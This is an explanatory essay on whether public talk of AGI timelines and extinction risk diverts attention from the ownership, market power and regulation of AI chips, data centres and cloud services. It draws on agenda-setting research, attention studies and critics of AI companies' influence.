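# Does attention to AGI timelines crowd out the governance of AI infrastructure?

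## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some think it could be catastrophic. Critics argue that this debate draws public and political attention away from who owns AI infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud services), how much market power those owners have, and who writes the rules for them. Crowding out means that attention to one issue reduces the attention another would otherwise get. The critics' claim assumes that the public and its institutions can deal with only a limited number of issues at once. Some people who worry about AGI reply that the two concerns support each other, and others think that something else, such as rivalry with China, draws attention away from both.

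### AGI, timelines and existential risk

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) describes AGI in much the same way, as machines that match or exceed human cognitive abilities on a wide range of tasks. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) collects several quite different definitions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Because definitions vary, people who agree on what AI can do today can still disagree about whether AGI is near.

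An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, though since September 2026 the US administration has also used the word for AI in general. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A short timeline and a high estimate of existential risk are separate beliefs, though critics often treat them as one position. An investor, for example, may expect AGI within three years and look forward to it.

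### Who owns the infrastructure

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, electricity supply and cloud services that developers use to train and run AI models. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is only a rough guide to TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing.

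The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that the big technology companies use. Google is the exception, getting about three quarters of its AI computing capacity, or "compute", from chips of its own design, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) compares Nvidia's sales to large cloud operators with what the five largest of them spent on property and equipment. Those sales fell from a peak of 33.2 cents for every dollar spent to 26.8 cents three quarters later, in the June quarter of 2026. The spending also covers things other than chips, so the fall does not necessarily mean that rival chips are gaining.

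A handful of companies buy most finished AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI measures compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors needed to match a chip's peak speed. The figures are estimates based on company disclosures and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* treats some data centres that outside investors partly own as belonging to technology companies, and leaves out chips smuggled into China.

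The largest data centres are mostly in the United States. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reported Epoch AI's July count of more than 60 very large sites in operation or under construction, of which China had three. According to Chen, the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion in the June quarter, 87% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects spending of $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027.

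The AI build-out affects the public through its demand for electricity. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. AI companies buy much of their power from utilities, which also supply households, so a data centre can cause disputes over household electricity bills.

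Companies rent computing capacity to one another through cloud services. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of a $168 billion quarterly market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. A year earlier, their shares were 29%, 20% and 13%. Google has gained on the other two, but the three companies' combined share fell only from 62% to 61%, while the market grew by 55%. These figures, too, cover all cloud infrastructure, not only AI.

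The companies that build the models are at the top. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The right-hand column draws on *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
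| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly its parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own, some of it shared with investors |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, against a world total of more than 15 million in early January 2026, so well over half of AI compute was used for something other than building and running the best-known models. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* raises the possibility that the top developers will take a much larger share within a few years.

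OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most closely associated with predictions of AGI, therefore mostly rent their computing power from cloud providers. A rule for companies that train powerful models would bind them without changing the cloud providers' market position, while a rule on competition between cloud providers would mainly affect the providers. Google would be subject to both rules.

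### Three questions that often merge

"Infrastructure governance" can refer to at least three different arguments. The first is about where data centres go, what land and power they use, and who pays. The second is about the concentration of ownership and market power described above. The third is about who writes the rules, whether towns, states, national governments or, through lobbying and election spending, the companies.

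The dispute over a data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, involves siting, ownership and who has the final say. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, a July 2026 essay by Schneier and Sanders, describes how local officials voted to reject the project, which OpenAI and Oracle back. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement, and the project went ahead. The vote was about siting, but the developers could overcome it because of the money behind them, which is a matter of ownership. The outcome raised the question of whether a town has the final say at all. The essay also notes that the Trump administration is willing to override state objections and use federal land.

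Schneier and Sanders support local opposition to data centres, but they worry that it "obscures" the concentration of power in AI companies. They suggest that the companies can lose a fair number of planning fights without serious harm. If Schneier and Sanders are right, one part of infrastructure governance can crowd out another even when attention to AGI plays no part. It also follows that evidence about one of the three questions cannot stand in for evidence about the others. For example, a wave of local votes against data centres would show that people care about siting, but little about whether anyone is examining the cloud market.

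### From the pause letter to 2026

The dispute took its present shape in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The March letter also included a call for oversight of large pools of computing power, but as a way to control dangerous models, not to check the market power of those who own it.

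*Nature*'s editors answered in June 2023 with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. They also said the industry might welcome such talk because the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

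Price, who quotes these passages, thought the editorial reckless. He argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk, and points out that experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far higher. He also asks why governments should not deal with near and distant risks together. His principle is a good reason to keep extinction on the agenda, but it does not determine how much of the agenda extinction should take up. Price accepts that time and money are finite, so the critics' complaint about priorities remains partly unanswered.

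The passages Price quotes from the editorial contrast future catastrophe with present risks in general. Infrastructure became more central to the dispute as spending on it grew. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a very large data-centre project, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Two months later Salvaggio argued that governments were making policy around the industry's promise of AGI. For example, he said that some experts were "doubling down" on energy use in the hope that AGI would one day solve the climate crisis, and that this put off decisions people could make now.

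A broader dispute over the pace of change arose the same year. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, described a very fast route to AGI and beyond. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI was better understood as a "normal" technology, whose effects would take decades to spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained why they saw little middle ground between the two views. By mid-2026 the argument had reached election campaigns. Schneier and Sanders report that political groups linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of "AI safety" in a New York congressional primary. They argue that both companies profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important problem. Public concern about advanced AI then rose sharply in the autumn.

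### How far AI has come, and what "speculative" means

AI has advanced faster since early 2025 than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It passed that mark in April. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $100 billion by July.

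Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

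Todd has a stake in this, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he counts his own misses and most of his figures are easy to check. The record is also less one-sided than his title implies. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were also fairly close, though the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly by Todd's account, since what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

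An older survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, still appears often in this debate. It asked 475 researchers whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Salvaggio cited the result in March 2025 as grounds for doubting that AGI was imminent. But the question was about whether a particular method would work, not when AGI would arrive. Developers have since combined larger models with other techniques, such as giving a model more time to work on each problem, so AGI could be close even if the respondents were right about scaling.

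This record bears on critics' frequent description of AGI as "speculative". Calling it that in 2023 meant making at least two claims, that nobody knew when AGI would arrive and that the abilities it would need were remote. The first is still true, because every AGI date is a forecast, and a good record on benchmarks does not turn the next forecast into a fact. The second claim has held up poorly. Todd recounts that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make advances of this kind in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

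Salvaggio calls AGI speculative in a further sense, because it is "an imagined social arrangement" with no agreed specification, and no test score can refute that. Existential risk is a separate question, which depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them. Success in mathematics is little evidence of either.

Infrastructure also involves speculation, because companies are building for demand that they expect but do not yet have. Schneier and Sanders think the boom in data centres may be a brief spike, like the fibre-optic cable bubble of the early 2000s, if smaller models that run on people's own devices take over much of the work. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds no sign of a slowdown so far. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

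## How one issue can displace another, and how to tell

Whether talk of AGI crowds out attention to infrastructure is a causal question. Social scientists have studied how issues compete for attention since at least the 1980s, in cases involving wars, budget deficits, epidemics and climate change. Their theories explain why attention is limited, but their tests have had mixed results, partly because "attention" can mean several things.

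### Carrying capacity

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in the news media and other "public arenas", each of which can deal with only so many at once. Success in one arena helps a problem grow in others, until competition, limited capacity and the need for fresh drama hold it back. According to a summary that Hudson quotes in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. AGI could therefore become a celebrity while energy regulators and competition lawyers kept some attention on infrastructure.

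*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) makes the stronger claim that agenda-setting is generally a zero-sum game, in which one issue rises only if another falls. Zhu distinguishes the issues that interest groups promote, those in the news, those the audience cares about, those each policymaker cares about, and the "policy agenda", the priorities that policymakers settle on together. The later agendas have room for fewer issues. A television network's evening news ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories, while survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average. Zhu thinks budgets are the best measure of the policy agenda, because they record who actually gets what.

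In Zhu's model, the change in public concern about an issue from one week to the next is

Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Qᵢ*) − *c* Σ(*Nᵢ* × *P*)

*P* is the share of people who call the issue the country's most important problem, and *M* is the amount of news coverage it gets. *Qᵢ* and *Nᵢ* are the same two quantities for a competing issue *i*. On the right side of the equation, these quantities are from the week before. The researcher estimates the strengths *b* and *c* from the data. The first sum represents people who switch to the issue from its competitors because of its coverage, and the second represents people who switch from the issue to its competitors.

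Zhu tested the model on the three issues that most concerned Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. The deficit and the war competed as predicted. Coverage of the deficit shifted people's concern from the war to the deficit, mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. War coverage shifted concern from the deficit to the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again during the military build-up. But coverage of both issues increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters' frequent speculation about what the deficit and the war would do to the economy.

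Zhu concluded that issues usually compete because four of the six relationships between them had the predicted sign, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The weekly opinion figures were interpolated from only 16 polls, and the three issues made up just 40% of the public's answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that issues can displace one another than that they usually do.

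In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out that governments get around the limits of individual attention by having specialised committees and agencies work on many subjects in parallel. But major changes usually need the president, Congress or the courts, which can concentrate on only a few subjects at a time. Jones and Baumgartner describe a "crowding effect", in which a warning that would lead to action in a quiet period leads to none when the agenda is full. Policymakers who are busy with tax fairness, for example, may miss a decline in public health services until the services need a large repair. Policy in any one area therefore tends to stay much the same for years and then change in a burst.

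If this is right, a shortage of attention would affect some infrastructure rules more than others. A state utility commission could keep setting electricity rates for data centres while national politicians talked about AGI, but a new competition law for cloud services would need those politicians' time. Walgrave and colleagues call attention a necessary condition for political action. It would not guarantee the law, though, because getting a hearing is much easier than getting a policy changed, according to Jones and Baumgartner.

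### The finite pool of worry

A related idea in psychology is the "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber of Princeton University developed to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. People have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Some research on the recession that began in 2008 supported this idea. It found that concern about climate change fell as economic worries grew. COVID-19 then provided a better test, because it arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to public opinion on the climate.

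Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately during the pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. An early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Attention to terrorism also fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose, much as concern about the recession had in Zhu's data, presumably because the pandemic was also an economic issue.

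Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Three months into a lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% thought COVID-19 was. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began.

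Climate's share of tweets can fall just because people post more about something else. That probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because pandemic tweets would have had to make up more than half of all tweets, and tweets with the word "covid" made up 1.5%. Some decline might have happened anyway, since the year before the pandemic was unusually busy for climate protest. But even the quietest month of that year had a higher share of climate tweets than any month from March to August 2020.

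Other measures of online attention moved the same way. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook dropped by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires. Smirnov and Hsieh's *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) linked higher daily COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer climate tweets. The total number of climate tweets fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to TBR News Media's coverage of the study, *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*.

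There is some evidence that worry itself can be displaced. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when COVID-19 surged, though the link weakened each year from 2020 to 2022. This does not necessarily contradict the British results, because tweets record what people choose to write on a given day, while a survey asks everyone in the sample. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that people in Nanjing, China, saw air pollution as less of a risk in 2022 than in 2018–19.

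A survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023 had the opposite result. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, report that about 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. They suggest that a severe crisis can make people more alert to other dangers. But they have no pre-war data, so the people the war affected most may have been more worried before it began.

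The evidence for a limit on attention is much stronger than for a limit on worry. Climate change was already a familiar concern for many people by 2020, which may have kept their worry steady. The ownership of data centres is a newer issue for most people, so concern about it could be easier to displace.

### Where displacement can happen

The critics' claim could be true of public concern, news coverage, official agendas, or money and staff. Each has different limits and needs a different measure.

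| Where | What is limited | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Time, mental effort and possibly worry | Surveys of what people think is important or threatening |
| News coverage | Front pages, broadcast time, reporters | Counts of stories |
| Official agendas | Leaders' time, hearings, debates | Topics of speeches, hearings and bills |
| Money and staff | Budgets, grants, people with the right skills | Spending and staffing records |

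Each of these can change while the others stay the same. During the pandemic, climate change got less attention online, but public concern about it fell little. News coverage and public discussion can also move in opposite directions. Climate tweets were still falling in 2021, although the traditional media covered the subject more than before. An official agenda might change alone if a parliamentary committee gave all its AI hearings to extinction risk while newspapers and voters continued to argue about electricity bills. Money and staff could also shift alone. A regulator with ten AI specialists might move eight of them from cloud competition to testing advanced models, with no change in what ministers or journalists talked about.

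AI infrastructure's place on official agendas is hard to measure because the subject spans several policy topics. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, used an AI model to sort more than 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments into 21 standard policy topics. A speech on a data centre's power supply would probably count as energy, and one on the cloud market as commerce or technology. A researcher who looked only at speeches under "technology" could wrongly conclude that parliaments were ignoring infrastructure.

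### Share and level

Suppose that AI as a whole gets 100 units of attention in one year, and infrastructure gets 20% of it, or 20 units. The next year AI gets 150 units and infrastructure's share falls to 15%. Infrastructure now gets 22.5 units, which is more than before, although a chart of shares would show a decline. It would get less than the original 20 units only if its share fell below 13.3%.

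We can't tell from the observed numbers in this example whether AGI crowded out infrastructure, because that depends on what would have happened without the talk of AGI. If AI would have received 150 units of attention anyway, say because companies were spending so much on data centres, and infrastructure would have kept its 20% share, infrastructure would have received 30 units. Talk of AGI then reduced infrastructure's attention by 7.5 units, even though its total rose. But if talk of AGI brought in all 50 extra units, and infrastructure would otherwise have stayed at 20, then it increased infrastructure's attention by 2.5 units.

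An issue's share of attention matters most where the total is fixed, as it nearly is for a front page or a legislature's calendar. The absolute amount matters more when an issue needs only a certain minimum, such as enough staff to investigate a merger. Counts of news stories or governance documents by topic are usually given as shares, so readers also need the totals to work out the amounts.

### When a new issue enlarges the total

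Jones and Baumgartner's crowding effect implies that a new issue is less likely to displace others when there is room on the agenda. Capacity can also grow, as when a legislature sets up an AI committee or a newspaper hires a reporter to cover data centres. Zhu doubted that extra news outlets did much to expand the public's capacity, because they do not give people more hours in the day, and found little evidence that more outlets meant more issues in the news.

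Coverage of one issue can also draw attention to a related one. The recession gained attention from coverage of the deficit and the war because it was part of those stories, and Zhu cites research in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Infrastructure would gain attention in the same way if reports about the race to AGI regularly explained who owned the data centres, but it would gain much less from reports that dealt only with whether machines might escape human control.

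Growing attention to AI may also displace attention to other issues, such as housing or climate policy. AGI and infrastructure could then both gain attention even if the zero-sum theory holds for the whole agenda. A study of AI issues alone would miss the loss elsewhere.

### What would count as evidence

The most important requirement is an estimate of how much attention infrastructure would have received with less talk of AGI. Experiments provide this kind of comparison by showing different material to randomly chosen groups. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. Survey experiments on AI use the same method with messages about extinction and present harms. Such experiments can show how one message affects a reader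 soon afterwards, but not what shapes a parliament's agenda over three years.

Outside experiments, researchers have to compare places, periods or issues that had more exposure to AGI talk with those that had less. Estimating how much attention infrastructure would have received without AGI talk helps, if it is done before looking at the results. Otherwise a critic could dismiss any rise in attention to infrastructure by saying it would have risen further, and no result could count against the claim that AGI talk crowds it out.

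Attention to AGI must also rise before attention to infrastructure falls below its baseline, which is why Zhu used the previous week's coverage to predict changes in opinion. It is hard to know how long a delay to allow for when studying legislation. If Jones and Baumgartner are right about long neglect followed by bursts, a study that ended before a burst would make postponement look like lasting displacement, and one that began with the burst would show no displacement.

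Finally, researchers have to rule out a third cause that affected both issues. A new government might promote AGI and weaken infrastructure rules because it was close to the industry. The rules could then have weakened without any talk of AGI. A third cause can also hide displacement. The release of a powerful new model could prompt both predictions of AGI and plans for more data centres, so attention to both could rise even if one was taking time from the other.

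Liu and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in Nanjing. By 2022 the air was cleaner and people trusted the government more to control pollution, so either change might have explained why they saw less risk. Neither predicted how much risk people saw in the statistical models, which left the pandemic as the likelier explanation. But the study compared two periods in one city, and other things could have changed between them. The same difficulty applies to any simple before-and-after comparison of AI policy from 2023 to 2026, when AI's abilities, spending on data centres and the US administration all changed.

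## The case that AGI talk diverts attention from infrastructure and power

Critics of AGI talk make four main arguments, often several in one essay: that it takes up time, that it makes every present harm look small, that it raises the standing of the companies that issue the warnings, and that it leads lawmakers to regulate the wrong thing. Only the first is strictly about a shortage of attention. The other three could be right even if newspapers and parliaments discussed data centres every day.

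### Time spent on hypothetical systems

O'Sullivan makes the most literal version of this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema*. He writes that every moment people spend debating how to control an AGI that does not exist is taken from addressing the harm that algorithms do to millions of people now. In his account, company leaders focus public debate on a hypothetical catastrophe, which draws attention and money to it. Governments then, he says, write rules for future systems while the laws that protect workers fall out of date.

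O'Sullivan cites three government initiatives as evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, but its strongest duties applied to developers whose models exceeded a set amount of training computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before O'Sullivan wrote. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, concentrated on extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act has a section on the future risks of very capable models, although, as he acknowledges, it also tries to regulate present harms. These initiatives show where governments put some of their effort, but not what they would have done about ownership or labour if there had been less talk of superintelligence.

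Most of the harms O'Sullivan describes are also not about infrastructure. Of the seven things he lists that governments could do now, only restricting energy use is directly about infrastructure. The other six are regulating automated management, supporting content moderators, limiting surveillance, auditing bias, protecting democracy and giving priority to mental health. AGI talk could displace all six without displacing scrutiny of the cloud market.

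He comes closer elsewhere, when he contrasts Elon Musk's warnings about superintelligence with the 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants that, by his figures, Musk's AI company puts into the air of Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class community in Memphis. He also suggests public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources. Lennard (2026) addresses infrastructure directly in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres while technology executives get very rich.

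Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why people who care about both problems might still neglect one. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, they accept that long-term risks are real and that work on them could in theory help with present ones. They think it doesn't help when people set priorities by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. In their account, longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. If a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a million lives, which outweighs any benefit from a rule that makes data-centre owners pay for new power lines.

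But extinction would be a serious concern even without counting future generations. It would kill everyone now alive, so a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of about 80 million people. Someone who rejects longtermism but accepts the 1% would still put AGI high on the agenda. Loi and colleagues have a better objection, which is to the 1% itself. Such figures come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, so no one can check them the way they could check the odds of a coin toss, by tossing the coin many times. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't make low estimates more credible than high ones.

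Critics of AGI talk cite money and access as evidence that priorities have already shifted. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. But the foundation might otherwise have spent the money on malaria rather than on research into cloud monopolies. The fellowship shows a route for influence, but not what Heinrich did differently because of it.

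### The argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Because people expect AGI to solve almost anything, any harm done in building it looks small. AI Now's main example is Eric Schmidt. By its account, he dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway, so the best hope was to build more data centres and let AGI solve it.

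In this example, Schmidt was talking about data centres, and he set the objection aside because of what he expected AGI to deliver. A count of news stories or hearings would not detect this kind of diversion, because infrastructure could get plenty of attention while the people who wanted rules for it still failed to get them.

The reasoning is flawed because AGI's benefits are a reason to reject a rule only if the rule makes AGI less likely. Suppose AGI would be worth a million units of benefit and a rule on data centres is worth 50. If the rule has no effect on AGI, society can have both. But if it lowers the chance of AGI by even one in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 units, which is more than the rule is worth.

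Limits on building or on electricity use could plausibly reduce the amount of computing capacity. A rule that stopped a cloud provider from favouring its own AI products over its customers' might change only who could use that capacity, unless it also discouraged investment. AI Now's argument is therefore more convincing about why siting and energy rules lose than about why market power goes unchecked.

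AI Now also thinks the promise of AGI protects the position of the largest companies. Developers improved their models by adding data and computing power, which favoured the few companies that already controlled both. The belief that AGI is just ahead keeps investment flowing into more data and computing power. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints, but nobody can easily check a promise to transform civilisation at an unspecified date. AGI can seem close enough to justify spending now while remaining distant enough to put off accountability. He points to OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, when researchers had not agreed on what AGI was or whether anyone could build it.

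Belsunces Gonçalves builds his theory from statements by AI leaders and does not test whether investors acted on them. He also places the pause letter six days after OpenAI head Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, but the letter came out that March. Some forecasts are easier to check than he suggests. He cites DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is now close. Investors also have a plainer reason to fund AI companies than they had in early 2025, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have grown so fast.

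AI Now draws a parallel with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion in the 1980s. The programme promised broad advances in AI at a time when many Americans feared Japanese dominance of the field. AI Now says it failed even on its own terms. The episode shows that a distant promise and fear of a foreign rival can lead a government to spend public money. But it is a poor guide to what the present spending will produce, because today's AI has delivered large advances, at least in mathematics and programming.

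### Companies as guardians

In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026), a former British government strategist, describes a contradiction facing the leaders of AI companies. To raise capital, they have to say that their technology will transform the world. But if it is even a fraction as transformative as they claim, private companies are hardly best placed to guide it. Mulgan thinks they deal with this through seven moves: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. They support ethics centres and safety testing as an alternative to legislation, issue statements about extinction that fill the news, and above all try to stop governments from creating institutions strong enough to challenge them. O'Sullivan calls the role that the companies gain "humanity's reluctant guardians".

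Part of Mulgan's evidence is that the warnings have achieved little. Britain launched what is now the AI Security Institute at its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, but he says the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon. In his view, an open letter from a 2015 meeting of AI leaders in Puerto Rico and its successors all led to nothing. He also reports that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists, and that the industry's federal lobbying budget exceeded $40 million in the first half of 2026.

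The companies clearly have the means to fight legislation, but the lobbying figures do not show that talk of extinction helps them do it. Frightening warnings could just as easily make voters demand stricter rules. Loi and colleagues suggest one reason the companies might not mind such talk. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it does not, profits no longer matter, so a company loses little by worrying about extinction. This is true of publishing safety research, but not of the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for, which could have cost the leading developers a great deal.

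Alberto Toscano's *The Superintelligence Racket* (In These Times, 2026) ties the warnings more closely to infrastructure. He borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's definition of a racketeer as someone who "produces a danger and, at a price, the shield ...". Toscano argues that AI companies build systems they call potentially catastrophic, then tell the public that failing to back them is the greater danger. He sees the warnings as a way to hold the public to ransom while opposition to data centres grows.

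Toscano's main evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale in November 2026. The 335-page document has 93 pages of risk factors, which include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also shows that Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing power through the mid-2030s, or about $276 billion in all. The three companies are also Anthropic's investors, customers, distributors and competitors. According to a *New York Times* report he cites, Google paid $33 billion for a stake now worth over $140 billion, and Amazon paid $18 billion for one now worth over $250 billion.

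The contracts are good evidence that a company known for its warnings depends on the owners of the infrastructure, and that the owners gain when it succeeds. They do not show that fear of extinction brought in the money, because a company with fast-growing sales and little hardware of its own would have to rent computing power anyway. The risk factors are even weaker evidence. US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, and investors can sue over an omission, so a warning in a prospectus is not necessarily a sales pitch.

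An example from Belsunces Gonçalves fits Tilly's definition better. Altman, whose company is trying to build AGI, also co-founded Worldcoin, an identity and payment system that its makers present as a foundation for life in the age of AI. He therefore has a stake in both the technology that creates the problem and a proposed remedy.

O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows more clearly how infrastructure confers power. When the non-profit board tried to remove Altman, many employees threatened to leave. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's main funder and cloud provider, and it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. These events suggest that the board, which was responsible for OpenAI's mission, had less influence than the staff and the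 company that supplied the computing power. This is a safer conclusion than O'Sullivan's, which is that the whole affair was about profit.

In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) argues more specifically that AI companies use unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by coordinating to slow AI progress. Toscano quotes a critic who called the plan a cartel that would use regulation to hold back new competitors.

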